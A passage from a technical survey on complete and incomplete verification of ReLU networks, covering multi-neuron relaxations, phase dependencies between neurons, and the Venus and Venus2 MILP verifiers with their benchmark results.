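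*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced k-ReLU, a general way to derive such inequalities. It takes a group of k neurons, bounds their joint pre-activations by a polytope, and cuts the polytope into one piece for each combination of phases, so that the ReLUs are linear on each piece. The relaxation is the smallest convex set that contains all the pieces, so an empty quadrant contributes nothing to it.

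Joint inequalities can help even when no quadrant is empty. In one of their examples, the pre-activations z1 and z2 cover the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which reaches all four quadrants. With outputs y1 and y2, the joint relaxation adds

2y1 + 2y2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2.

Since 2·ReLU(z) − z = |z|, the new inequality describes the diamond in terms of the ReLU outputs. At z1 = z2 = 0, the triangles allow both outputs to be 1, while the new inequality limits their sum to 1. In a small network built around this diamond, adding the inequality lowers the upper bound on an output from 5 to its true maximum of 4.

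On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, grouping neurons in pairs shrank the volume of the computed output box by seven orders of magnitude, and grouping them in threes shrank it by nine. The box has one dimension for each of the ten digits, so the range for each digit became about five times narrower on average with pairs and eight times narrower with threes.

Some dependencies involve three or more neurons and cannot be found by examining pairs. For example, three neurons with pre-activations x1, x2 and x1 + x2, for inputs in [−1, 1], have no pairwise dependencies. But the third cannot be positive when the other two are negative, or negative when the other two are positive. A joint relaxation of all three can take this into account.

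The computation needed grows quickly with group size, because a group of k neurons has 2ᵏ pieces and an exact convex hull takes a long time to compute. PRIMA, the incomplete verifier that REDNet helped above, therefore uses many small overlapping groups, usually of three or four neurons. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022) bounds each group by limiting every sum of its pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3ᵏ − 1 constraints. For a and b, these include the limit a − b ≤ −0.3 that creates the dependency. PRIMA then adds one output at a time and approximates the hull in polynomial time. The approximation may be looser than the true hull, but it never excludes values the neurons can take. WraLU, a later method presented in *ReLU Hull Approximation*, produces fewer and tighter constraints in less time.

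These inequalities can also be used inside a complete search. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents MN-BaB, which gives each inequality a multiplier and optimises the multipliers on a graphics processor. Its branching rule favours neurons that strongly affect the bound through these inequalities. The tighter relaxation reduces the number of subproblems, which helps most on networks with many unstable neurons.

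In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) try to get most of the benefit of multi-neuron relaxation with less computation. Their extension of Marabou selects two or three important neurons from a single layer and derives joint inequalities only for those. For each inequality, it computes a bound under every combination of the neurons' phases and keeps the loosest, so the inequality holds whichever combination occurs.

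With this method as the initial bounding step, Marabou solved 301 of 344 robustness queries. It solved 202 with DeepPoly alone, and 94 with joint inequalities for nearly all neurons, which took too long to compute. However, none of the test networks used only ReLUs. Most of the gain came from one network, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98. That network used leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. On a network that combined ReLU, sign and maximum functions, both versions solved 18 of 36 queries.

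The calculation can also show that a combination of phases is impossible, which for two ReLUs is a dependency. Shmuel and Katz have not yet used this information to guide the search.

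## Dependencies between neurons in different layers

Two neurons in the same layer are related only through the inputs they share. Neurons in consecutive layers are directly connected, since one neuron's output, multiplied by a weight, is a term in the other's pre-activation. A single subtraction is therefore enough to find some dependencies between layers, but others pass through several neurons and take more work to find.

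### The test for consecutive layers

Let p be an unstable neuron whose output lies between 0 and u, and let q be an unstable neuron in the next layer that receives this output with weight w. Interval arithmetic gives bounds on q's pre-activation. The upper bound U is q's bias plus the largest possible contribution of each neuron in p's layer, and the lower bound L is q's bias plus the smallest possible contribution of each.

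If p is inactive, it contributes 0. What this does to the bounds on q depends on the sign of w:

- If w is positive, p contributes between 0 and w·u. Removing its largest contribution lowers the upper bound to U − w·u, and the lower bound stays the same.
- If w is negative, p contributes between w·u and 0. Removing its smallest contribution raises the lower bound to L − w·u, and the upper bound stays the same.

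Lemma 3 of Botoeva and colleagues checks whether the new bound fixes the phase of q.

| Dependency | Condition |
|---|---|
| p inactive → q inactive | U − w·u ≤ 0 |
| p inactive → q active | L − w·u ≥ 0 |

The verifier doesn't have to check the sign of w first. If w is negative, U − w·u is larger than U, and U is positive because q is unstable, so the first condition fails as it should. The second condition fails in the same way if w is positive.

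In the four-neuron network, n21 = ReLU(n11) − ReLU(n12) has the range [−1, 2]. The output of n12 is at most 1 and has weight −1, so if n12 is inactive, the lower bound on n21 rises to −1 − (−1)·1 = 0 and n21 is active. For example, at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, n12 is −2 and n21 is 2. The output of n11 is at most 2 and has weight 1, so if n11 is inactive, the upper bound on n21 falls to 2 − 2 = 0 and n21 is inactive.

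Such dependencies are rarer in wide layers because the first condition requires U to be no larger than p's contribution. If 50 neurons can each add up to 0.1 to q, one of them can force q to be inactive only if U is between 0 and 0.1. Botoeva and colleagues therefore look for dependencies during the search, when earlier splits have fixed many phases and a single neuron matters more.

On the digit classifier, dependencies between layers helped more than same-layer ones. Venus took 30.1 seconds on average with only dependencies between layers, 33.0 seconds with only same-layer dependencies, and 25.8 seconds with both.

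### Using the test with tighter bounds

The subtraction is valid only if U and L are interval sums. A tighter bound on q may not include the full contribution of p, so subtracting that contribution can remove too much.

Suppose the four-neuron network had another second-layer neuron, n24, with pre-activation ReLU(n11) + ReLU(n12) − 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives it an upper bound of 2.5. DeepPoly bounds the sum of the two ReLU outputs by 2, which lowers the upper bound on n24 to 1.5. If the verifier subtracted 2 from this bound for an inactive n11, it would get −0.5 and wrongly conclude that n24 is inactive. At x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, n11 is −1 but n24 is 0.5. With the interval bound, the test gives 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the verifier correctly infers no dependency.

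The verifier can safely use tighter bounds on the outputs of p's layer as long as it computes U and L from those bounds by interval arithmetic before subtracting.

### Dependencies that start from an active neuron

Lemma 3 also states that no dependency leads from an active neuron to a neuron in the next layer. This is true of the dependencies that interval bounds can detect. If p has pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u, assuming that it is active narrows them to [0, u]. Its output range was already [0, u], so the bounds on the next layer do not change.

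The network itself can have such dependencies. Write t for x1 − x2, so that n11 = t and n12 = −t. Then

n21 = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t.

This makes n21 equal to −n12, so n21 must be inactive whenever n12 is active. Interval arithmetic does not detect this dependency because, even after assuming n12 is active, it allows n11 to output 2 while n12 outputs 0.

### Chains of dependencies

A verifier can recover the missing dependency by combining two others:

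n12 active → n11 inactive → n21 inactive.

The second link comes from Lemma 3. The first is the same-layer dependency that Venus's strict test misses but constrained optimisation finds.

Together with "n12 inactive → n21 active", these two links exclude six of the eight configurations of n11, n12 and n21.

| n11 | n12 | n21 | Excluded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | inactive | n12 inactive → n21 active |
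| active | inactive | inactive | n12 inactive → n21 active |
| inactive | inactive | active | n11 inactive → n21 inactive |
| inactive | active | active | n11 inactive → n21 inactive |
| active | active | inactive | n12 active → n11 inactive |
| active | active | active | n12 active → n11 inactive |
| inactive | active | inactive | nothing; occurs when x1 < x2 |
| active | inactive | active | nothing; occurs when x1 > x2 |

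Apart from ties at x1 = x2, the two remaining configurations are the only ones that occur.

The two dependencies from Lemma 3 leave four configurations, and the same-layer dependency reduces these to two. In this network, neither kind of dependency is enough on its own to leave only two.

A chain can also fix a neuron's phase outright. The neuron n23, with pre-activation 2.5 − ReLU(n11) − ReLU(n12), is always active, but its interval bounds are −0.5 and 2.5. If n11 is inactive, the lower bound rises to 1.5, and if n12 is inactive, it rises to 0.5. Either one therefore forces n23 to be active. Using the contrapositive of the first dependency gives

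n23 inactive → n11 active → n12 inactive → n23 active.

The assumption that n23 is inactive contradicts itself, so n23 is active over the whole region.

*Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021) automates the search for chains of dependencies in Venus2, the successor to Venus. Venus2 builds a directed graph with one vertex for each phase of each unstable neuron and one edge for each dependency. A depth-first search from a vertex collects every phase that follows from it. If the search reaches both phases of the same neuron, no input is consistent with the starting phase, and Venus2 discards that subproblem.

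### When zero breaks a chain

The two dependencies from Lemma 3 also form a chain of their own:

n11 inactive → n21 inactive → n12 active.

The conclusion is true in this network, but the argument is not valid in general. A counterexample has two independent inputs x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], two first-layer neurons with those values as their pre-activations, and a second-layer neuron with pre-activation ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2). Lemma 3 gives the same two kinds of dependency, again with bounds of exactly 0. The chain would then imply that x2 cannot be negative when x1 is negative, which is false.

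When both inputs are negative, the second-layer neuron is exactly 0, and one dependency labels it inactive while the other labels it active. Either label is harmless alone, but a verifier that enforces both dependencies will discard a quarter of the input region, along with any counterexample there.

This problem arises only when a bound is exactly 0, which is unusual with trained weights and non-zero biases. A verifier can avoid it by treating 0 as active only and inferring "inactive" only from a strictly negative upper bound. In the four-neuron network, it would then lose the dependency "n11 inactive → n21 inactive", because the bound there is exactly 0.

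*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) gives two related rules that avoid this clash and need only the signs of the weights and the bias:

- A neuron with a bias of at most 0 can be active only if some active neuron feeds it through a positive weight.
- A neuron with a bias above 0 can be inactive only if some active neuron feeds it through a negative weight.

Only the first rule applies when the bias is 0, so the two rules cannot contradict each other. For n21, the first rule means that n11 must be active whenever n21 is. Most neurons have many positive and negative weights, so the rules involve many neurons at once. For example, if a neuron has a negative bias and 30 positive weights, the first rule can fix it as inactive only after all 30 predecessors with positive weights are inactive.

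### Why consecutive layers are not enough

Botoeva and colleagues look for dependencies between layers only in consecutive layers. They state in Lemma 2 that a configuration that satisfies every consecutive-layer dependency also satisfies every dependency between layers further apart. If so, checking consecutive layers would be enough to reach the smallest possible set of configurations.

A network with three unstable neurons in successive layers disproves the lemma. Let A have a pre-activation between −2 and 2, let s be an independent input in [−1, 1], and let

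B = ReLU(A) + s,  C = ReLU(B) − 1.5.

s can reach B without skipping a layer by passing through a neuron with pre-activation s + 1. This value is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and B's bias subtracts the 1.

If A is inactive, B is at most 1 and C is at most −0.5, so A inactive forces C inactive. Now consider the configuration in which A is inactive but B and C are active. It violates this dependency, yet both of its consecutive pairs can occur:

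- A is inactive and B is active when A = −1 and s = 1, which gives B = 1.
- B and C are both active when A = 2 and s = 1, which gives B = 3 and C = 1.5.

No valid dependency between consecutive layers can exclude either pair. The only such dependency in this network is "B inactive → C inactive". It leaves six of the eight configurations, but only five of those six occur.

The lemma fails because a neuron's phase gives only the sign of its pre-activation, not its size. When A is inactive, B can be in either phase, but its value is at most 1, which is too small to activate C. C is therefore inactive whenever A is, but this dependency cannot be deduced by chaining phases through B, because the phases leave out the bound on B's value.

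Keeping track of sizes along one path at a time would not be enough either, since partial effects can add up. Replace B by two neurons with independent inputs s1 and s2 in [−1, 1]:

B1 = ReLU(A) + s1,  B2 = ReLU(A) + s2,  C = ReLU(B1) + ReLU(B2) − 2.5.

Each of B1 and B2 can be as large as 3. If A is inactive, both are at most 1, so C is at most 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5 and is therefore inactive too. Showing this requires combining the effects on B1 and B2, because the limit on B1 alone gives only C ≤ 1 + 3 − 2.5 = 1.5, which leaves C undecided.

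The configuration with A inactive and the other three neurons active again violates no consecutive-layer dependency. Even a complete list of the phase combinations possible in each pair of consecutive layers would not exclude it, because A can be inactive while B1 and B2 are active (A = −1, s1 = s2 = 1), and B1, B2 and C can all be active (A = 2, s1 = s2 = 1).

The error in Lemma 2 does not make Venus unsound. Every dependency it correctly derives remains valid, and the missing ones only leave it with more configurations to examine. Venus's ablation cannot measure how much time this adds, because the digit classifier has only two hidden layers. Venus2 also misses these dependencies if it uses only the two tests from Venus. Kouvaros and Lomuscio bound the number of edges in their graph by a multiple of L·S², for L layers of at most S neurons. That is enough for pairs within a layer and in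 consecutive layers, but there could be about L²·S² pairs across all layers.

### Propagating a phase through the whole network

To find the dependency from A to C, a verifier can assume that A is inactive and recompute the bounds for every later layer. In the last example, interval arithmetic gives B1 and B2 the range [−1, 1] and C the range [−2.5, −0.5]. One forward pass combines both partial effects because it propagates numerical bounds rather than phases from layer to layer.

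*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used this kind of propagation before Venus. In its verifier, Planet, a SAT solver chooses the phases. After each choice, Planet propagates bounds through the network and passes any newly implied phases back to the SAT solver, which may derive more. Planet solves a linear program only when this finds nothing new. Trying propagation first makes sense because it takes time proportional to the size of the network, while linear programs take up most of Planet's running time.

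Planet also propagates backwards. Ehlers gives the example of a max-pooling node that takes the outputs of two ReLUs and returns the larger one. If the rest of the problem requires the node to output at least 0.5 and one of the ReLUs is inactive, the other must be active. The two ReLUs are in the same layer, but the dependency between them comes from a later layer.

Planet can also derive conditions on larger groups of neurons. It minimises the sum of the outputs of all undecided ReLUs in a linear relaxation. If the minimum is above 0, at least one of these neurons must be active under the phases chosen so far, although this does not show which one.

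Venus also recomputes bounds after the MILP solver has assumed that some neurons are inactive. It would therefore find C inactive after a split on A, even though it cannot record the dependency beforehand with its tests. Recording it in advance requires a separate pass for each assumption. In a network with six layers of 256 neurons, testing the effect of one first-layer neuron on the next layer involves 256 weights, and continuing to the last layer involves about 262,000 more. Davis and Wu make such passes for both phases of every unstable neuron.

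A forward pass with interval arithmetic still gives no new information when a neuron is assumed to be active. The verifier also has to use the assumption as a constraint on the inputs, as in the clipping method of Zhou and colleagues. With this constraint, assuming that n12 is active fixes n11 as inactive.

Clipping the bounds of n11 may still not fix the phase of n21. Before the split, DeepPoly gives n21 the upper bound 2(n11 + 1)/3. If the verifier keeps this formula and only substitutes n11 ≤ 0, it gets n21 ≤ 2/3, which does not fix the phase. The formula still contains the triangle relaxation of n11, which is no longer needed. The verifier can recompute the formula or use the dependency "n11 inactive → n21 inactive" instead.

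An assumption about a later neuron is harder to use, because the neuron's pre-activation is not a linear function of the inputs. Zhou and colleagues replace the pre-activation with one of its linear bounds, which gives a valid but weaker constraint. If n21 is active, the formula above gives 2(n11 + 1)/3 ≥ 0, or n11 ≥ −1, which was already known. The contrapositive of "n11 inactive → n21 inactive" gives a stronger constraint, that n11 cannot be negative when n21 is positive. Forward propagation from an early neuron can therefore find backward dependencies that backward propagation misses.

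Davis and colleagues point out that recomputing symbolic bounds with CROWN after an assumption narrows a neuron's range can make the bounds looser. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by the line y = z if the upper bound on its input z is larger in absolute value than the lower bound, and by y = 0 otherwise, so narrowing the range can change which line it uses.

For example, let x lie in [−1, 1.5] and consider a later neuron with pre-activation ReLU(x) − x + 0.5. CROWN uses ReLU(x) ≥ x, which gives a lower bound of 0.5 and proves the neuron active. Suppose another neuron, with pre-activation x − 0.9, is inactive. The range of x then shrinks to [−1, 0.9], and CROWN switches to ReLU(x) ≥ 0. The lower bound falls to −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, so the later neuron now appears unstable.

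Davis and colleagues therefore used phases deduced from simulated splits only in Marabou, not in α,β-CROWN. However, the looser bounds and the bounds from before the assumption are both valid, so a verifier that keeps the tighter of the two for each neuron never loses a phase it has already fixed.

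## Using dependencies in a MILP search: Venus and Venus2

Venus and Venus2 both use the MILP solver Gurobi, but they use dependencies differently in the search. Venus lets Gurobi choose the splits and adds dependencies as constraints while Gurobi runs. Venus2 chooses the first splits itself, fixes the phases that each split forces, and passes the resulting smaller programs to Gurobi.

### Recomputing dependencies during the search

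As Gurobi searches, it fixes phase variables to 0 or 1, so at any point it is working on a partial configuration, an assignment of phases to some of the unstable neurons. It can pause at such points to run a user's own code, in what is known as a callback. In some of these callbacks, Venus runs its dependency analyser, which takes four steps:

1. Set the output range of every neuron that Gurobi has assumed inactive to [0, 0].
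2. Recompute the bounds of the neurons that are still unstable.
3. Test pairs of these neurons for dependencies within a layer and between consecutive layers.
4. Add a constraint to the MILP for each dependency.

The first two steps can find dependencies that do not hold at the root. For example, the neuron n24 has pre-activation ReLU(n11) + ReLU(n12) − 0.5. At the root, n24 can still be either active or inactive when n11 is inactive. Once Gurobi sets n12 to inactive, the upper bound on n24's pre-activation falls from 2.5 to 1.5. If n11 is also inactive, the bound falls to −0.5, so n24 must be inactive too.

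Botoeva and colleagues give the analyser's running time as O(k·s²) for k layers of at most s neurons, which is proportional to the number of pairs of neurons it may have to test.

### Dependency cuts

Venus turns each dependency into a *dependency cut*, an inequality on the phase variables. The cut for "n12 inactive → n21 active" is

1 − δ21 ≤ δ12.

If n12 is inactive, δ12 is 0 and the cut forces δ21 to be 1. If n12 is active, the right-hand side is 1 and the cut has no effect.

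A dependency that relies on earlier assumptions needs a longer cut, because the inequality stays in the program when Gurobi moves to another part of the search tree. The dependency "n11 inactive → n24 inactive" holds only while n12 is inactive. At x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, n11 is inactive but n24 is active, so the inequality δ24 ≤ δ11 would exclude a real input. Venus therefore adds the phase variable of n12 to the right-hand side:

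δ24 ≤ δ11 + δ12.

If n12 is inactive, the extra term is 0 and the cut enforces the dependency. If n12 is active, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the cut has no effect.

For the general form, let γ be 0 if a neuron is in the phase named in the dependency and 1 if it is in the other phase. This makes γ equal to δ for an inactive phase and to 1 − δ for an active one. The cut for a dependency from p to q is then

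γ(q) ≤ γ(p) + Σδ + Σ(1 − δ),

where the first sum covers the neurons that Gurobi has assumed inactive and the second those it has assumed active. Botoeva and colleagues prove that the cut enforces the dependency inside the current subtree and has no effect on configurations outside it.

The extra terms keep the cut valid but also weaken it. A cut that Venus derives under 20 assumptions contains 22 phase variables and excludes a quarter of the configurations in its subtree, but only about one in four million of all configurations. It also has little effect on a relaxation that lets the phase variables take fractional values. If each of the 20 variables differs from its assumed value by 0.05, the extra terms add up to 1 and the cut excludes nothing.

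### When a cut improves the bound

Even cuts without extra terms may not tighten the relaxation before a split. Consider again the property y2 − y1 < 1.2 in the four-neuron network, for which the big-M relaxation gives an upper bound of 4/3. Venus can add two cuts at the root:

- 1 − δ21 ≤ δ12
- δ21 ≤ δ11

The relaxation reaches 4/3 with δ11 = 1/3 and δ12 = 2/3. Setting δ21 to 1/3 satisfies both cuts there, so they do not improve the bound.

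The cuts do help after a split on n21, which was useless without them. If n21 is inactive, the first cut forces δ12 to be 1. The output of n12 then equals its pre-activation, and the maximum of y2 − y1 drops to 1. If n21 is active, the second cut forces δ11 to be 1, and the maximum is again 1. Both maxima are below 1.2, which completes the proof.

### The cost of adding cuts

Every cut adds a row to the linear programs that Gurobi solves afterwards, including those in parts of the tree where the cut excludes nothing. Finding the dependencies also takes time, because Venus has to recompute bounds and test pairs of neurons. Botoeva and colleagues therefore run the analyser in only a small fraction of callbacks.

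Of the frequencies tested, those between 0.00014 and 0.00025, or roughly one callback in every 4,000 to 7,000, gave the lowest average solving time on 100 images of handwritten digits. Running the analyser more often took more time than it saved, and running it less often missed useful dependencies.

### Splitting the input region

Venus also splits the input region before it builds any MILPs. It tries halving the range of each input and picks the input whose two halves have the highest average share of stable neurons. This works well for networks with few inputs, but each split doubles the number of subproblems and may fix few phases if there are hundreds of inputs.

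To decide when to stop, Venus gives a subproblem p at depth d the score

(r(p) − r(P)) / d^(1/m),

where r is the share of stable neurons, P is the original problem and m is a setting. It splits p only if the average score of the halves would be higher. For example, suppose that 10 per cent of neurons are stable in the original problem, 30 per cent in a subproblem at depth 2, and 31 per cent on average in its halves. With m = 4, the score would fall from 0.168 to 0.160, so Venus would stop. With m = 20, it would rise from 0.193 to 0.199, so Venus would split again.

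Botoeva and colleagues used m = 4 for image classifiers and m = 20 for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs. They switched off the dependency analyser for ACAS Xu, so Venus's results on those networks don't show whether dependency analysis helps.

### Venus against earlier verifiers

The experiments compared Venus with three complete verifiers: Marabou, the simplex-based solver from earlier sections; Neurify, which combines symbolic bounds with splitting; and NSVerify, which uses a plain MILP encoding. NSVerify is the natural baseline because, according to the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), its developers went on to create Venus.

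The MNIST classifier had two layers of 512 neurons, and each pixel could vary by 0.05. The CIFAR-10 classifier had layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 neurons, and each pixel could vary by 0.01. The time limit was one hour per query and 24 hours per benchmark.

| Verifier | MNIST: solved of 100 | Total time (s) | CIFAR-10: solved of 100 | Total time (s) | ACAS Xu: solved of 172 | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
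| Venus | 100 | 5,953 | 100 | 857 | 170 | 19,643 |
| NSVerify | 95 | 26,907 | 100 | 6,899 | 6 | 86,400 |
| Neurify | 65 | 126,007 | 76 | 87,178 | 167 | 23,629 |
| Marabou | 0 | 86,400 | 0 | 86,400 | 156 | 140,917 |

Venus solved the most queries on MNIST and ACAS Xu and tied with NSVerify on CIFAR-10, where it was eight times faster. Its 21-fold advantage over Neurify on MNIST is misleading because Botoeva and colleagues counted each of the 35 queries on which Neurify ran out of memory as a full hour, which accounts for all but seven seconds of Neurify's total time. On the MNIST queries that Venus, NSVerify and Neurify all solved, Neurify averaged 0.11 seconds and Venus 9.10. Neurify was also about twice as fast on the shared ACAS Xu queries and generally better at finding counterexamples, but Venus could finish the hard queries.

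Venus was 4.4 times faster than NSVerify on the shared MNIST queries and 6.2 times faster on the shared CIFAR-10 queries. These figures combine the effects of dependencies, tighter bounds, input splitting and a stronger encoding.

### What the dependencies contributed

An ablation on the MNIST classifier separates some of these effects. The "ideal" formulation in the table adds inequalities that link each neuron's output directly to its inputs, which gives the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron. The average covers only the 97 of 100 queries that every configuration solved.

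| Configuration | Solved, of 100 | Average time (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M encoding | 98 | 38.15 | 13,555 |
| Input splitting | 98 | 42.58 | 11,410 |
| Ideal formulation | 100 | 36.02 | 6,778 |
| Input splitting and ideal formulation | 100 | 36.75 | 8,278 |
| Dependencies between layers | 99 | 30.06 | 8,561 |
| Dependencies within layers | 98 | 33.03 | 10,427 |
| Both kinds of dependency | 98 | 25.81 | 9,729 |
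| Everything | 100 | 26.52 | 5,953 |

Both kinds of dependency together cut the average time by 32 per cent, while the ideal formulation cut it by 6 per cent. The ideal formulation still had the lower total time, 6,778 seconds against 9,729, because the average excludes three queries on which it was much faster. Venus solved all three in a total of about 3,300 seconds with the ideal formulation, but spent about 7,200 seconds on them with dependencies alone, nearly all of it on two that timed out.

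So dependencies saved more time on most queries, while the ideal formulation helped with the hardest ones. Three queries are too few to show that this pattern is general, or to explain why Venus solved 99 queries with dependencies between layers but only 98 after adding those within layers. One possible reason is the computation the extra cuts require.

All the techniques together made Venus only 1.4 times faster than its big-M configuration on the 97 queries. Venus's lead over NSVerify was much larger, though on a different set of queries. Much of that lead probably came from features that stayed on during the ablation, such as Venus's symbolic bounds.

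Botoeva and colleagues report only solving times and the number of solved queries, not how many dependencies Venus found or how many neurons those dependencies fixed. We therefore cannot tell whether the gain came from a few strong dependencies or many weak ones.

They also varied the perturbation radius from 0.01 to 0.2 on the MNIST classifier. Venus averaged less than 90 seconds per image at every radius and was slowest between 0.05 and 0.07. Smaller radii are faster because the bounds are tight, and larger ones because counterexamples are easier to find. The ablation used a radius of 0.05, which is at the edge of this slowest range.

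### Choosing splits by dependency degree

In Venus, Gurobi chooses which neuron to split on, and Venus's cuts help only as far as Gurobi uses them. Venus2 makes the first splits itself, choosing neurons whose phases force those of many others, and removes the forced neurons' phase variables before it calls Gurobi.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio define a neuron's *dependency degree* using the dependency graph described earlier. The vertices reachable from the neuron's active phase form its active dependency tree, and those reachable from its inactive phase form its inactive tree. The degree is the total number of vertices in the two trees.

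Venus2 then splits as follows:

1. Build the dependency graph and find the neuron with the highest degree.
2. Create one subproblem in which this neuron is active and one in which it is inactive.
3. In each subproblem, fix every neuron in the corresponding tree.
4. Repeat these steps on both subproblems until they reach a chosen depth.
5. Encode the remaining subproblems as MILPs and solve them in parallel.

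If Venus2 discards one subproblem because its tree contains both phases of some neuron, the search continues with one subproblem instead of two.

In the MILPs, Venus2 requires the pre-activation to be at most 0 only for neurons that it splits on and assumes inactive, not for neurons that the split forces to be inactive.

### What the degree leaves out

The degree adds the sizes of the two trees, so it does not show how evenly a split divides the configurations. In the earlier chain of ten neurons, each active neuron forces the next to be active, so only 11 configurations are possible. The k-th neuron's active tree contains that neuron and all later ones (11 − k vertices), and its inactive tree contains that neuron and all earlier ones (k vertices), so every neuron has degree 11.

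But some neurons are better to split on than others. Splitting on the first leaves one configuration in the active half and ten in the inactive half. Splitting on the fifth divides them more evenly, into five and six, so the search can reach every configuration in fewer levels.

A neuron can also have a high degree because of only one of its phases. The neuron in the earlier example whose active phase forces nine others also has degree 11, but splitting on it leaves one configuration in the active half and 512 in the inactive half.

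The degree also doesn't depend on the property being verified. A neuron may force many others that barely affect the relevant output, while a neuron with no dependencies may cause most of the looseness in that output's bound. Davis and colleagues' lookahead branching simulates splits instead of counting forced phases.

### Keeping the graph affordable

For L layers of at most S neurons, Kouvaros and Lomuscio give the time to choose one split as O(L·S³·(L + S)). This covers testing up to about L·S² pairs, with up to S² steps for each, and searching the graph from every vertex. For six layers of 256 neurons, the expression comes to about 26 billion. Real graphs are smaller because they include only unstable neurons, but building a new one for every subproblem is still slow.

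Venus2 therefore uses one graph for several splits, which Kouvaros and Lomuscio call *iterative branching*. It recomputes the bounds and builds a new graph only when no remaining neuron has any dependencies. The old graph misses dependencies that appear after the first split, so Venus2 may not choose the neuron with the highest current degree.

A second measure avoids the graph on easy problems. Venus2 first gives the original MILP to Gurobi and counts the subproblems Gurobi explores. It starts its own splitting only if this count passes a threshold, which was 500 for ACAS Xu and the six-layer MNIST network, 5,000 for the four-layer network and 10,000 for the two-layer one. Intermediate thresholds worked best, because a low threshold means building graphs for easy problems and a high one leaves hard problems with Gurobi for too long. Intermediate splitting depths were also best, because neurons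 with high degrees run out as splitting continues.

### Venus2 against other verifiers

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested Venus2 on the fully connected ReLU networks from the first VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. They used 186 ACAS Xu problems and 150 robustness problems on MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer. Each problem had a time limit of 30 minutes. Each cell below gives the number of solved problems, with the average time in seconds in brackets.

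| Network | Radius | Venus2 | Venus | MIPVerify | nnenum | VeriNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (186 problems) | – | 186 (11.3) | 184 (123.3) | 125 (807.1) | 186 (1.8) | – |
| MNIST, 2 layers (25) | 0.02 | 25 (0.3) | 25 (0.6) | 25 (0.3) | 25 (1.7) | 25 (50.1) |
| MNIST, 2 layers (25) | 0.05 | 25 (2.8) | 25 (5.5) | 25 (2.9) | 25 (19.1) | 22 (216.0) |
| MNIST, 4 layers (25) | 0.02 | 25 (4.3) | 24 (83.6) | 25 (20.9) | 24 (96.5) | 20 (360.1) |
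| MNIST, 4 layers (25) | 0.05 | 25 (383.1) | 3 (1,603.1) | 6 (1,407.0) | 6 (1,267.8) | 15 (1,080.2) |
| MNIST, 6 layers (25) | 0.02 | 25 (120.9) | 9 (1,112.2) | 19 (362.5) | 21 (293.0) | 16 (648.1) |
| MNIST, 6 layers (25) | 0.05 | 25 (605.7) | 3 (1,595.0) | 0 (1,800.0) | 6 (1,270.9) | 8 (1,237.9) |

MIPVerify is the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, and nnenum combines geometric descriptions of the reachable values with splitting on phases. The table omits Eran, Marabou and Neurify, which also solved fewer problems than Venus2.

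Venus2 solved all 336 problems, 43 more than nnenum, the next best. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also report that it was 145 per cent faster, averaging 96.6 seconds against 237.0 for nnenum. Problems that nnenum failed to solve strongly affect that comparison. On ACAS Xu, where both tools solved everything, nnenum was six times faster. nnenum and VeriNet also solved more of the MNIST problems within 100 seconds. Kouvaros and Lomuscio attribute this to the time Venus2 spends building graphs and MILPs, which is worthwhile only on harder problems.

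Venus2 gained most on the deeper networks. On the two-layer network, it was no faster than MIPVerify at the smaller radius and only marginally faster at the larger one. The original Venus solved only 39 of 100 problems on the deeper networks, compared with 50 for MIPVerify. Its dependency cuts evidently did not make up for whatever MIPVerify did better.

### Does the choice of neuron matter?

Venus2 differs from Venus in several ways, so the table alone cannot show how much the dependency degree contributes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore changed one feature of Venus2 at a time on the MNIST problems at radius 0.05.

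| Configuration | 4 layers: solved of 25 | Average time (s) | 6 layers: solved of 25 | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Venus2 | 25 | 383 | 25 | 606 |
| Random choice of neuron | 23 | 712 | 18 | 1,105 |
| New graph for every split | 24 | 472 | 17 | 1,097 |
| Single thread | 24 | 501 | 21 | 1,154 |

On the six-layer network, choosing neurons by degree solved 25 problems, while choosing them at random solved 18. This is good evidence that the degree carries useful information, but random choice is a weak baseline. The experiment does not compare the degree with the rules in other verifiers that estimate a split's effect on the output bound.

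Reusing the graph mattered about as much as choosing good splits. Without reuse, Venus2 solved one fewer problem on the six-layer network than it did with random splits, so building the extra graphs cancelled the benefit of choosing better splits.

Parallel processing explains only part of Venus2's improvement over Venus. Venus2 solved 21 of the six-layer problems on one thread, while Venus solved three using several threads.

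### Later comparisons

Other groups' results are less favourable to Venus2. The first VNN-COMP in 2020 did not rank its entrants, though SAIL (2020), the Imperial College London group behind both Venus and VeriNet, described the two tools as among the top performers on several benchmarks. In 2021, the organisers ran all tools themselves on rented cloud machines of similar cost. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) rank Venus2 seventh among twelve tools and a random-testing baseline.

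The overall rank is partly a matter of coverage, because Venus2 entered only three of the nine benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, it came fifth but solved 184 of 186 problems, one fewer than the winner, nnenum. On the MNIST networks that Kouvaros and Lomuscio had used, it came seventh:

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| VeriNet | 39 | 21 | 60 |
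| Venus2 | 31 | 16 | 47 |
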